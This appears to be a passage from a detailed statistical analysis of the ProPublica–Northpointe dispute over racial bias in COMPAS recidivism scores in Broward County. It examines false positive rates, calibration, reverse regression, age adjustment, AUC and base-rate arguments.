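A less strict remedy limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of the reported differences that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/m of the threshold, the second with 2/m, and so on, where m is the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. For the four rates, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05.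 The difference in positive predictive value has the largest p-value, 0.052, which is just above its limit.

Cherian and Candès used the stricter kind of control to certify that a group is treated adequately and the looser kind to flag possible problems, because they judged a false certificate more harmful than a false flag. They searched about 50 groups, formed from race, sex and age, for false positive rates more than 5 points above the average, and kept the false discovery rate at 10 percent. Among Black defendants, they flagged the younger groups, and they flagged nearly every group under 25 regardless of race. The high false positive rates that ProPublica found for Black defendants are therefore also a problem for young defendants in general.

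A search for groups with low positive predictive values flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. ProPublica had already found that, among people with high scores, 47.5 percent of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. Northpointe offered a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### The gap among people with low scores

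Follow-up time creates another multiple-testing problem. A researcher could compare Black and white defendants after six months, a year or two years, and report whichever result looked best. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) tested every follow-up time at once.

Han and colleagues followed 8,690 Black and white defendants from their first release until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason, or the end of the records. They compared the two groups within each risk label using a log-rank test. On each day with a rearrest, this test compares the number of rearrests in one group with the number expected if both groups had the same risk, and it adds up the differences over time. They took the largest deviation over the whole follow-up, then shuffled the race labels at random 2,000 times and recorded the largest deviation each time to see what chance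 alone could produce. This permutation test corrects for having looked at every follow-up time.

Among people with low scores, no shuffle produced a deviation as large as the real one, so the p-value was 0.0005, the smallest possible with 2,000 shuffles. Black defendants with low scores were rearrested sooner and more often. The p-values for medium and high scores were 0.41 and 0.66.

The gap among low scorers first passed the corrected threshold 270 days after release. It may have opened much earlier, before enough rearrests had accumulated to detect it. Han and colleagues therefore advise following people for well over six months. They also argue that the choice of follow-up time helps explain why studies of the same data disagree.

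Han and colleagues checked whether the coarse labels explain the gap by comparing only people with identical scores. The gap among low scorers remained significant (p = 0.033), so they concluded that the spread of scores within the low label does not cause it. The much weaker p-value suggests the more modest conclusion that the spread does not explain all of the gap.

They also tested the result by moving a random 10 percent of the low-scoring Black defendants up to medium and 10 percent of the medium-scoring white defendants down to low. The gap stayed significant in all 100 attempts. After adjustment for other demographic and charge characteristics, Black defendants with low scores were still rearrested at 1.25 times the rate of white defendants with low scores (interval 1.09 to 1.43). So the adjustment that removed the average race difference in Flores and colleagues' regressions does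 not necessarily remove it among low scorers.

The data do not establish that the racial gap exists only among people with low scores. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the two groups differ; showing that requires a test of the difference between them. In ProPublica's two-year counts, Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants by 6.1 percentage points among low scorers and by 3.8 points among people labelled higher risk. The difference between those gaps is 2.3 points with a standard error of 2.6, so it could easily be chance. The disputed interaction in the Cox model, which makes much the same comparison, is also inconclusive.

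### Testing whether a gap is small enough

Most of the tests so far check whether a gap is exactly zero. That is a strange standard for a risk score, because two large groups almost never have exactly the same rate of anything. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, drew samples of different sizes from datasets that included COMPAS and measured the smallest gap in error rates that their test could detect. The test detected smaller gaps as the samples grew.

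With too little data, the same standard can miss large differences. Tang and colleagues propose issuing a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval contains zero. Suppose an auditor had records for only 60 people who did not reoffend, with the same racial mix as in Broward County. A gap of 21.4 percentage points in the false positive rate would then have a z-value of 1.8, and the tool would receive the certificate.

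Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The auditor first chooses a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, and then assumes that the true gap is at least that large. The tool passes only if the data rule this out. The usual method, TOST (two one-sided tests), tests separately whether the gap is too large in each direction. At the 5 percent level, the tool passes if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within the tolerance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends the method for pricing models because a large sample then helps a fair model pass instead of making it fail over a trivial gap.

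In the larger Broward file, the 90 percent interval for the racial gap in positive predictive value runs from 0.6 to 7.1 points. This establishes equivalence within a tolerance of 10 points, but does not establish equivalence within 5. Establishing equivalence would require a tolerance of about 9 points for the gap among low scorers and just over 24 points for the gap in false positive rates.

Nobody in the 2016 dispute named a tolerance, and choosing one after seeing these intervals would defeat its purpose. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) requires the auditor to fix the allowable gap in advance and to state which direction counts as harmful. With COMPAS, Black defendants could object if their positive predictive value were lower, because more of their higher-risk labels would then be wrong, but it is higher in both files.

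### Which question each test answers

| Question | Test | Answer in the Broward data |
|---|---|---|
| Among people who did not reoffend, were Black and white defendants equally likely to be labelled higher risk? | Difference in false positive rates | No |
| Among people labelled higher risk, did both groups reoffend equally often? | Difference in positive predictive values | Uncertain, and the answer changes with the file |
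| Among people with low scores, did both groups reoffend equally often? | Difference in two-year rates, or log-rank test | No, Black defendants reoffended more often |
| Does race help to predict rearrest once the score, age and sex are known? | Race term in an adjusted regression | No clear evidence on average, but some among low scorers |
| Does the score separate high-risk from low-risk people equally well in both groups? | Interaction term | Uncertain |
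| Is a gap small enough to accept? | Equivalence test | Depends on a tolerance that nobody set |

The racial differences in false positive and false negative rates pass a significance test, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Stucchio wrote as though such a test could decide whether the error table was evidence of bias, but it cannot identify the cause of a difference. A difference in base rates could produce unequal error rates even if a given score meant the same risk for everyone.

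## The claim that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score

Northpointe accused ProPublica of ignoring base rates. ProPublica replied that it had accounted for them in the logistic regression behind its 45 percent figure, which adjusts for later recidivism. The regression shows a racial difference in scores too large to be chance. But the 45 percent figure applies to only one kind of defendant, and adjusting for later recidivism does not account for base rates. The model also lacks most of the questionnaire answers that go into the score, so it cannot show where the difference comes from.

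### How a coefficient of 0.477 became 45 percent

The regression predicts whether a defendant got the higher-risk label. These are ProPublica's estimates for the 6,172 people in the model, without the terms for other racial groups:

| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.526 | 0.079 | |
| Black | 0.477 | 0.069 | 1.61 |
| Under 25 | 1.308 | 0.076 | 3.70 |
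| Over 45 | −1.356 | 0.099 | 0.26 |
| Female | 0.221 | 0.080 | 1.25 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 0.011 | 1.31 |
| Misdemeanour charge | −0.311 | 0.067 | 0.73 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.686 | 0.064 | 1.99 |

The odds of a label are the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it, so a 60 percent chance means odds of 1.5. Each coefficient is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio. The coefficient for race is 0.477, and e^0.477 is 1.61, so a Black defendant's odds of the higher-risk label were 1.61 times those of a white defendant with the same values on the other predictors. The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.41 to 1.85. The coefficient is 6.9 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about six in a trillion.

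An odds ratio of 1.61 means that the odds of a higher score, not the chance, were 61 percent higher for Black defendants. Converting that ratio into a relative risk requires a baseline chance, and D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, which reruns the model, shows the baseline that produces 45 percent. It is the chance for a person whose predictors are all zero in the model, a white man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no new offence in the next two years. His odds are e^−1.526, or 0.217, which is a chance of 17.9 percent. For a Black man with the same profile, the odds are 0.217 × 1.61, or 0.350, and the chance is 25.9 percent. The relative risk is therefore 25.9 / 17.9, or 1.45.

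At any other starting point the relative risk is different. Take a white defendant with a 60 percent chance of the label. His odds of 1.5 become 2.42 for a comparable Black defendant, whose chance is 71 percent, so the relative risk is only 1.18. The coefficients give these chances for some particular people:

| Defendant | White | Black | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man over 45, misdemeanour, no priors, did not reoffend | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.57 |
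| Man aged 25 to 45, felony, no priors, did not reoffend | 17.9% | 25.9% | 1.45 |
| Man under 25, felony, no priors, did not reoffend | 44.6% | 56.4% | 1.27 |
| Man aged 25 to 45, felony, seven priors, did not reoffend | 58.8% | 69.7% | 1.19 |
| Man under 25, felony, five priors, reoffended | 86.0% | 90.8% | 1.06 |

The racial gap in percentage points, by contrast, is widest, at about 12 points, for people whose chance of getting the higher-risk label is near one half. Across the whole file, 33 percent of white defendants got that label, and for a white defendant with that chance, the relative risk would be 1.34.

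The 77 percent figure for violent crime comes from a similar model of the violence score, fitted to 4,020 people and adjusted for later violent offences. The race coefficient is 0.659 (standard error 0.108), an odds ratio of 1.93. At the reference profile, a white man has a 9.6 percent chance of a higher-risk label and a Black man has a 17.0 percent chance, making the Black man 77 percent more likely to get it. Youth raises this score so much that a white man under 25 who otherwise fits the profile has a 71 percent chance of the label. A comparable Black man has an 83 percent chance, making him 16 percent more likely to get it.

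Northpointe objected that ProPublica had miscalculated and misinterpreted these relative risks, and ProPublica's reply did not address the objection. The calculation is correct, since D-Lab gets the same 1.45 from the standard conversion formula. But *Machine Bias* misinterpreted the result by presenting the 45 percent as a fact about Black defendants in general, without saying that the figure applies to a man with no record.

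### Predicting the score from the outcome

Courts use a score to predict recidivism. ProPublica's model instead predicts the score from later recidivism and other variables, which statisticians call reverse regression. Regressions in the two directions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data.

Suppose a tool labels people in two groups of 1,000 each as low or higher risk. In both groups, 30 percent of those labeled low risk and 60 percent of those labeled higher risk go on to reoffend.

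| | Low label | Higher-risk label |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 people, 210 reoffend | 300 people, 180 reoffend |
| Group B | 400 people, 120 reoffend | 600 people, 360 reoffend |

A regression that predicts reoffending from the label and the group shows no group effect, because people with the same label reoffend at the same rate in both groups. The reverse regression, which predicts the label from reoffending and the group, shows a large disadvantage for group B. Among people who reoffended, the odds of the higher-risk label are 180 to 210 in group A and 360 to 120 in group B, an odds ratio of 3.5. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds are 120 to 490 and 240 to 280, which also gives a ratio of 3.5.

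The odds ratio is also 3.5 if one ignores reoffending (300 to 700 against 600 to 400), so adjusting for the outcome has removed none of the difference between the groups. This is because reoffending is a yes-or-no event, while risk is a probability. Of ten people who each have a 60 percent chance of reoffending, about four will not reoffend. The regression compares them with people who had a 30 percent chance and also did not reoffend. Their higher scores look undeserved, even though the scores matched their risk. Group B has more such people, so more of its scores look undeserved.

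In the Broward County counts that Flores and colleagues published, the odds of the higher-risk label were 2.75 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The ratio was 2.60 among those who did not reoffend and 2.48 among those who did. Later recidivism therefore explains very little of the racial difference in labels, and most of the fall from 2.75 to the 1.61 in ProPublica's regression must come from the other predictors, such as age and prior offences. So the regression does not rebut Northpointe's objection about base rates.

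The two regressions lead to conflicting conclusions. In the forward regression of Flores and colleagues, which predicts rearrest from the score, the race odds ratio of 1.09 was not significant and, if anything, suggested that the score is too lenient on Black defendants. The reverse regression suggests that it is too harsh on them. Flores and colleagues also found an odds ratio of 1.45 before adding the score, but this matches ProPublica's 45 percent only by coincidence.

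Both regressions give the results expected if the score overstated women's risk. In the reverse regression, women's odds of a higher-risk label were 1.25 times those of men with the same age group, record, charge and outcome. In the forward regression, their odds of rearrest were 0.61 times those of men with the same score, age and race. For Black defendants, only the reverse regression supports the claim that the score overstates risk, and that regression can show a group effect even when the score is accurate.

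### "Confused" variables

Flores and colleagues rejected this analysis entirely. They wrote that because the score comes before the recidivism, ProPublica appeared to "have their independent and dependent variables confused". They blamed this model for the conclusion that higher average scores for Black defendants indicate bias. In their view, a group with more rearrests should have higher scores, because the tool is supposed to predict rearrest.

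Northpointe had made a similar complaint in July, calling the reverse regressions misspecified. ProPublica answered that its model "wasn't trying to predict who would recidivate" but was testing whether race was related to getting a high score when other factors were held equal. ProPublica had found that neither those factors nor later recidivism, when added to the model, explained the racial gap.

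The charge of confusion fails because a regression can describe who got which score without following the order of events, and a false positive rate also groups people by something that happened after the scoring. Flores and colleagues were also a little unfair in treating the result as a difference in average scores, because the adjustments had already removed a good part of that difference. But ProPublica's question is narrower than whether the tool is biased. An unexplained gap in scores counts against the tool only if the regression measured the legitimate explanations properly, and it measured one of them, age, badly.

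### How the score depends on age

Age has a large effect on COMPAS scores, and Black defendants in these data were younger than white defendants, with a median age at assessment of 27 compared with 33. A poor adjustment for age could therefore make an effect of age look like an effect of race. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work out the correct adjustment without access to the COMPAS formula.

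COMPAS computes a raw score, which can take any value, and converts it into a decile. Northpointe's practitioner guide describes the raw score as a weighted sum of several subscales, the person's age, and their age at first arrest. Only the two age terms can lower it. Rudin and colleagues reasoned that at most ages the data should include someone arrested for the first time who scored zero on every subscale, and that this person would have the lowest possible raw score for that age. If the guide were right, the lowest raw scores plotted against age would lie on a straight line.

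The minimum scores at each age lie on a curve. For general recidivism, the minimum falls by 0.056 points per year up to age 33, by 0.033 per year until about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. For violent recidivism, it falls by 0.205 per year up to about 22 and by 0.026 per year after 48. A curve could also arise because there are more young defendants, and larger groups tend to contain more extreme values. Rudin and colleagues checked this by sampling no more than 150 people of each age, and the curve barely changed. The method still assumes that the data include people who scored zero on subscales the researchers could not see, and they call the result a conjecture.

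ProPublica's regression has only three age groups and treats everyone within a group as the same age. Both median ages, 27 and 33, fall in the group from 25 to 45. On the reconstructed curve, that six-year difference changes the raw score by 0.34 points, about as much as the difference between ages 20 and 26, which the regression puts in separate groups. The difference between ages 26 and 44 changes the score by 0.78 points, even though both are in the same group. If Black defendants were also younger within each group, the race coefficient would include some of the extra points they got for being younger. The width of the groups matters more here than the curvature, because three flat steps would also fit a straight line badly.

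It is harder to say how much of the 0.477 this explains. When Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on their own version of the data, with the same three age groups, the race coefficient was 0.521. To test race with a better adjustment for age, they subtracted the age curve from the raw scores and used criminal history, with and without race, to predict the remainder. Adding race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model, and from 0.521 to 0.506 for their most accurate method. They concluded that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" after accounting for age and criminal history.

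Those numbers may not justify the word "weak." If two groups of equal size differ by d points on average, knowing the group reduces the mean squared error by d²/4. By that rough rule, a racial gap of about 0.2 points would produce the improvement they found, and nearly four years of age make the same difference for a defendant under 33. Their work gives good reason to distrust the size of ProPublica's coefficient, but it does not show that a proper adjustment for age would bring it to zero.

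Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe that the guide gives a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and that transformations of variables were beyond its scope. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes this reply. Rudin and colleagues responded that the guide prints an equation, and they took the reply as a sign that the company does transform age. If it does, the reply supports the curve, but it does not justify ProPublica's age groups.

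Two of Northpointe's other objections were more damaging. Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, while COMPAS counts prior arrests, and their models "without age" still included age at first arrest. They answered that they had found no dependence on age at first arrest. When they recounted using arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relation between criminal history and the score, which weakens another of their claims, that the general score depends little on criminal history.

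### What the coefficient means when inputs are missing

According to Rudin and colleagues, the general score draws on 26 questionnaire items besides the two ages. Public records cover the four items on criminal involvement. The other 22, twelve on work and education and ten on substance abuse, are not in the public data. One of these asks how hard it is for the person, compared with others, to get a job that pays above the minimum wage.

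*Machine Bias* described the regression as a test that "isolated the effect of race". But the questionnaire has no item on race, and a computer program calculates the score from the answers without randomness. A regression with all the inputs and the right formula would reproduce the scores exactly, and its coefficient for race would be zero. The coefficient of 0.477 must therefore reflect inputs that the regression omits or, like age, includes in too crude a form. For example, if Black defendants more often reported trouble finding work, their scores would be higher than their age and record suggest, and the difference would appear in the coefficient for race.

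The tiny p-value does not solve the problem of the 22 missing items, because it reflects only how much the coefficient would vary from one sample of defendants to another, and every sample would lack the same items. Adding a million defendants would shrink the standard error but leave the coefficient about where it is. It would be a precise estimate, but still of a mixture of factors.

Still, the mixture suggests that something in the score besides a defendant's record and broad age group raises Black defendants' scores. Questions about jobs and drugs are obvious candidates. Whether that is unfair depends partly on whether those answers predict rearrest equally well for both races, which takes a forward regression to test, and partly on whether a court should hold a person's job prospects against them.

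Adding the missing answers to the model would not settle whether COMPAS is biased either. Rudin and colleagues point out that ProPublica's choice to adjust for age and criminal history implies that it would have accepted a score based on those alone. Adjusting for an input treats any racial gap it produces as justified. If the question about finding work were the unfair part of COMPAS, adding it to the regression would shrink the race coefficient and make the tool look fairer, even though the tool had not changed.

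## Northpointe's rebuttal that the scores were calibrated

Northpointe's main defence, which did not rely on regressions, was that a higher-risk label was about as likely to be correct for a Black defendant as for a white one. The company argued that courts should judge the tool by this standard. ProPublica's own counts largely support the claim about the label. But a tool can pass all of Northpointe's tests and still produce far more false positives in one group, so the defence did not refute ProPublica's findings. In its replies, however, ProPublica misdescribed its error rates and drew a false conclusion from its likelihood ratios.

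### Calibration, predictive parity and AUC

Defenders of COMPAS appealed to three properties that are easy to confuse. A score is calibrated across groups if a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in each of them. If 45 percent of white defendants with a score of 5 reoffend, then so do 45 percent of Black defendants with a score of 5. (Some definitions also require the score to be a probability that matches the actual rate. COMPAS gives only a rank from 1 to 10, so that stricter test does not apply.)

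Predictive parity requires equal predictive values at one cut-off. It ignores differences between scores on the same side of the cut-off.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures how well a score ranks people by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

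Each property can hold without the other two. The table shows how many people reoffended under each label in four invented groups. Medium and high together count as higher risk.

| Group | Low | Medium | High | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 65% | 0.77 |
| B | 20 of 100 | 75 of 150 | 40 of 50 | 57.5% | 0.72 |
| C | 20 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 65% | 0.70 |
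| D | 10 of 90 | 25 of 75 | 40 of 60 | 48% | 0.77 |

The score is calibrated between groups A and B because people labelled low, medium and high risk reoffend at rates of 20, 50 and 80 percent in both. But among people labelled medium or high, a larger share are medium in B than in A, which lowers B's predictive value and AUC. A and C have predictive parity, although people labelled high risk in C reoffend at the same rate as those labelled medium. A and D have the same AUC because D has half as many reoffenders as A under every label and the same number of non-reoffenders, which leaves the ranking equally good. But the reoffending rate under every label is lower in D.

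### What a court knows

In its July 2016 critique, Northpointe argued from the position of a judge, who knows a defendant's score at the hearing but not whether the defendant will reoffend. A false positive rate describes people who turned out not to reoffend, so the judge cannot apply it to the defendant. *Debating Algorithmic Fairness* (Hamilton, 2019), an independent audit of the exchange, quotes the company's view that such rates are "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency."

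Northpointe argued that the useful error rates are those measured among people with the same label, which it called "Target Population Errors". It called ProPublica's false positive and false negative rates "Model Errors". Of the defendants labelled higher risk, 37 percent of those who were Black and 41 percent of those who were white did not reoffend. Northpointe concluded that the tool was not biased against Black defendants.

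Northpointe was right that a judge can't know whether a defendant will reoffend, but an auditor looking back after two years does know and has no reason to ignore the outcomes. Northpointe used them too. Hamilton points out that the AUC, which the company offered as evidence of fairness, is calculated from true and false positive rates. She also found that the company's 2017 guide for practitioners cites similar error rates across groups in a California county as evidence of "model error fairness". It's hard to see why error rates wouldn't also be relevant in Broward County.

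To reach this conclusion, Northpointe also had to assume that a tool with similar predictive values cannot be biased in any other way, and it did not defend that assumption. ProPublica had likewise inferred bias from unequal error rates without defending the inference.

### Reoffending at the same score

Northpointe's 37 and 41 percent concern a single cut-off. Flores and colleagues made the broader claim of calibration, and they published the rates of reoffending under each label:

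| Label | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

The rates are similar but not equal, and every departure from calibration is in Black defendants' favour.

A better test uses all ten scores. Northpointe described the standard method, a regression that predicts recidivism from the score, race and their interaction, but Hamilton notes that the company did not run it. Hamilton ran it on the 5,278 people that Flores and colleagues used, but without their adjustment for age and sex. At a given score, the odds of reoffending were 1.14 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level, but the interaction was not.

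An odds ratio of 1.14 reflects a small difference. For a score of 5, Hamilton's coefficients imply that about 48 percent of white defendants and 51 percent of Black defendants reoffended. So the scores were roughly calibrated, as Flores and colleagues had said, but slightly lenient towards Black defendants.

Flores and colleagues also wrote that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after a conviction, and that testing them on pretrial defendants was enough to discredit ProPublica's study. This objection seems inconsistent with their own analysis, which used the same pretrial defendants as evidence that the tool was free of bias. Broward County was also giving these scores to judges before trial, so their accuracy in that setting mattered regardless of what the designers had intended.

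### Equal AUC and the smoothed curves

equivant put two claims in the title of its statement, "accuracy equity and predictive parity". Accuracy equity meant equal AUC. Northpointe reported a value of 0.69 for each racial group, according to Hamilton. Flores and colleagues got 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants, and the difference was not significant. The tool therefore ranked people about equally well within each group.

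Whether COMPAS's accuracy counts as good depends on the benchmark. Northpointe's 2009 validation study, which ProPublica quotes, treats an AUC of 0.70 or more as satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 as low to moderate. Flores and colleagues used a scale on which 0.64 is a medium effect and 0.71 a large one, and called the tool's accuracy moderate to strong.

Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had presented this kind of statistic as "percent accuracy". ProPublica replied that its methodology paper never used that term. But *Machine Bias* reported that the 2009 study found "an accuracy rate of 68 percent". That figure means that the score ranked 68 percent of pairs correctly, though most readers would take it to mean that 68 percent of predictions were correct.

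Equal AUC is weak evidence against racial bias. Suppose Northpointe had added two points to every Black defendant's score, on a scale with no upper limit. The change would be plainly biased, but it would not alter the order of scores among Black defendants, so their AUC would stay the same.

ProPublica also criticized Northpointe's ROC curves, from which the AUC is calculated. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate (the share of reoffenders labelled higher risk) against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. Northpointe's curves for Black and white defendants looked almost the same. ProPublica objected that the company had smoothed them, even though COMPAS scores are whole numbers, and that this hid differences between the groups. It published unsmoothed curves in which the differences were visible.

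The smoothing matters less than where the cut-offs lie. These are the rates in the file that Flores and colleagues used:

| Cut-off | Group | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | White | 22% | 50% |
| 5 or more | Black | 42% | 72% |
| 8 or more | White | 5% | 20% |
| 8 or more | Black | 14% | 38% |

The white point for a cut-off of 5 lies between the two Black points, close to the curve that would join them. Even when two groups have nearly the same curve, a given cut-off can fall much further along it for one group than for the other. Northpointe called the comparison of these rates inconclusive because the cut-off correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders, and also wrongly flagged a larger share of Black non-reoffenders than white non-reoffenders.

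The AUC calculated from the three labels, without smoothing, is 0.65 for white defendants and 0.68 for Black defendants. ProPublica was right that smoothing is a poor way to treat ten whole-number scores, but without it, COMPAS still does not rank Black defendants less accurately than white defendants.

### What the table's row names described

Northpointe accused ProPublica of presenting Model Errors as if they were Target Population Errors. The row name "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend" in *Machine Bias* does not specify what its percentages are percentages of. The counts allow three readings, and the same goes for the row on low scorers who reoffended:

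| Percentage of | Higher risk, no reoffence: white | Higher risk, no reoffence: Black | Low, reoffended: white | Low, reoffended: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with that outcome (ProPublica's figures) | 23.5% | 44.9% | 47.7% | 28.0% |
| People with that label | 40.9% | 37.0% | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| All defendants in the group | 14.2% | 21.8% | 18.8% | 14.4% |

Both rows should show the opposite racial pattern if the percentages are read naturally, as shares of the people with each label. The caption under the table has a similar problem. It describes Black people as "almost twice as likely" as white people to be labelled higher risk "but not actually re-offend". Taken literally, this compares shares of all defendants of each race, and the ratio is 1.5.

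ProPublica replied "Not so", explaining that it had reported differences in true and false positive rates. This is true of the numbers, and its method page correctly describes them as rates among defendants who did not reoffend, but the row names are still misleading.

ProPublica's reply for general readers then made the problem worse. Its statement about "higher risk defendants" presented false positive rates as the share of labels that were wrong. The reply also described the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend as people "categorized as higher risk", and claimed that white defendants were twice as likely as Black defendants to face new charges "after being classed as lower risk". Among people with low scores, white defendants were less likely to face new charges, at 29 percent compared with 35. Northpointe's complaint was justified, but it concerned how ProPublica described the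 disparity, not whether the disparity existed.

### The charge of a base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is judging how likely something is from a piece of evidence while ignoring how common it is. For example, if a disease is rare, most positive results from a good medical test can still be wrong.

Northpointe applied the charge to ProPublica's statement that the violence score was "remarkably unreliable" because only 20 percent of the people it flagged went on to commit a violent crime. ProPublica's counts support the company on this point. Of the 6,454 people in the violence table, 736, or 11 percent, had a new violent charge. The rate was 8 percent among those with a low score, so people labeled higher risk were more likely to have a new violent charge.

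The likelihood ratio of a higher-risk label, meaning the factor by which it multiplied the odds of reoffending, was 1.89 for the violence score and 1.94 for the general score, so the two labels were about equally informative. The general label would also have been right only 20 percent of the time if it had predicted an event as rare as a violent charge. Because 1,986 people had a medium or high violence score, even a perfect ranking could not have made more than 37 percent of those labels correct.

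The 20 percent figure still matters to a judge, because one who reads "higher risk" as "will probably commit a violent crime" will be wrong four times in five. The difficulty of predicting violent crime doesn't make that error less serious for the defendant. But the figure doesn't show that the violence score was much worse than the general one.

Northpointe also objected that false positive rates ignore base rates. Reporting such a rate is valid, because it accurately gives the share of people who did not reoffend but were labeled higher risk among all those who did not reoffend. But it is a fallacy to read the rate as the chance that a higher-risk label is wrong, as ProPublica's row names and its July reply presented it.

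### The likelihood-ratio argument

ProPublica replied that it had taken base rates into account through its logistic regression and through likelihood ratios. The regression does not account for base rates. ProPublica described likelihood ratios as a way to assess a test "independent of base rate". The ratio for a higher-risk label is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For Black defendants that is 72.0 / 44.8, or 1.61, and for white defendants it is 52.3 / 23.5, or 2.23. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one.

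Multiplying each group's prior odds by its likelihood ratio gives the predictive values that ProPublica had published in May, 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. These values contradict ProPublica's conclusion, which neglected base rates even though ProPublica was answering the charge that it had neglected them. The conclusion would have been correct if both groups had the same base rate. If 45 percent of each group had reoffended, the label would have meant a 65 percent chance of reoffending for white defendants and a 57 percent chance for Black defendants.

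The gap between the likelihood ratios is also consistent with predictive parity. If the label had been right for exactly 61 percent of the people who received it in each group, with the base rates unchanged, the ratios would have been 1.48 for Black defendants and 2.41 for white defendants, which are further apart than the real ones. A label that brings both groups to the same odds of reoffending must raise the odds by a smaller factor in the group that starts with higher odds.

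### The defendant's point of view

ProPublica's more persuasive reply was that defendants, as well as judges, have a stake in the score. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". Northpointe's premise about what the judge knows does not apply to a defendant who is sure she will not reoffend and is about to receive a score. If she is right, the false positive rate for her group is a reasonable estimate of her chance of being wrongly labeled, 45 percent if she is Black and 23 percent if she is white.

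ProPublica accepted that a group with more arrests would have more people classified as higher risk, but said this was "not the whole story." It said COMPAS classified 59 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, though 51 percent reoffended, and only 35 percent of white defendants, though 39 percent reoffended. It concluded that COMPAS had put too many Black defendants in the higher-risk category and underestimated the number of white reoffenders.

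Hamilton made the same comparison on the smaller file. Among Black defendants, 58 percent were labeled higher risk and 52 percent reoffended; among white defendants, the figures were 33 and 39 percent. Hamilton concluded that the tool was badly calibrated and harsher on Black defendants. But a higher-risk label is not a prediction that the person will reoffend. Flores and colleagues pointed out that an insurer that puts drivers in a risky class does not expect every one of them to crash. If everyone in a group had a 60 percent chance of reoffending, an accurate tool would label all of them higher risk, and 40 percent would not reoffend. If everyone in another group had a 30 percent chance, it would label none of them higher risk, and 30 percent would reoffend. A tool that estimated every person's risk correctly could therefore appear to have a large racial bias under ProPublica's comparison.

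The result also depends on the cut-off. Hamilton reported in a footnote that when only scores of 8 or more counted as risky, the tool flagged 27 percent of Black defendants and 11 percent of white defendants. Both figures are far below the share of each group that reoffended, so by the same reasoning the tool would underestimate the risk of reoffending in both.

The comparison does show which kind of error is more common for each group. Black defendants had 805 false positives and 532 false negatives. The difference of 273 people is the gap between the 59 percent labeled higher-risk and the 51 percent who reoffended. White defendants had 349 false positives and 461 false negatives. ProPublica was therefore right that the more common error was an undeserved higher-risk label for Black defendants and an undeserved low-risk label for white defendants. The finding for white defendants may not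 hold once the data are corrected. Barenstein's version of the two-year rule lowers the overall recidivism rate from 45 to 36 percent. If the white rate falls in proportion and the error rates stay the same, white defendants would have about as many false positives as false negatives.

ProPublica replied that the disparity in false positive rates grows at the stricter cut-off, which counts only high scores. This answers the complaint that ProPublica had created the disparity by grouping medium scores with high ones. It does not rebut Northpointe's own measure, because similar shares of white and Black defendants with high scores reoffended (73 and 75 percent).

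The stricter cut-off does expose a weakness in predictive parity among defendants with low or medium scores, which neither party discussed. In this group, 44 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants reoffended, a wider gap than under either label alone. The gap arises because 42 percent of the Black defendants in the group had a medium score, compared with 25 percent of the white defendants. Merging labels can thus produce quite unequal predictive values even when the scores are close to calibrated.

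### Two meanings of bias

In an August 2016 GitHub discussion under a file Abe Gong had posted, Jeff Larson gave a practical reason for ProPublica's approach: whoever uses the score will pick a threshold, and people above it will face more consequences. He added that Northpointe's own tables showed higher false positive rates for Black defendants at the thresholds above "low." He also corrected Gong's analysis, which had mistakenly compared the violence score with general recidivism. Gong accepted the correction and reported that the racial difference in average outcomes narrowed when he used the right score.

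Gong still thought the two sides were "talking past each other", because unequal false positive rates are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to show statistical bias. Larson claimed that the score "over predicts" Black defendants' risk. As Gong understood the term, that claim is false, because Black defendants reoffended at least as often as white defendants with the same label. Larson used it to describe the 805 Black defendants who were labeled higher risk but did not reoffend.

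Gong gave Northpointe too much credit when he wrote that it had evidence against statistical bias. The company's AUC results could not detect such bias, and its predictive values tested for it only at a cut-off. The regressions that tested for it properly came from Flores and colleagues the next month and from Hamilton in 2019.

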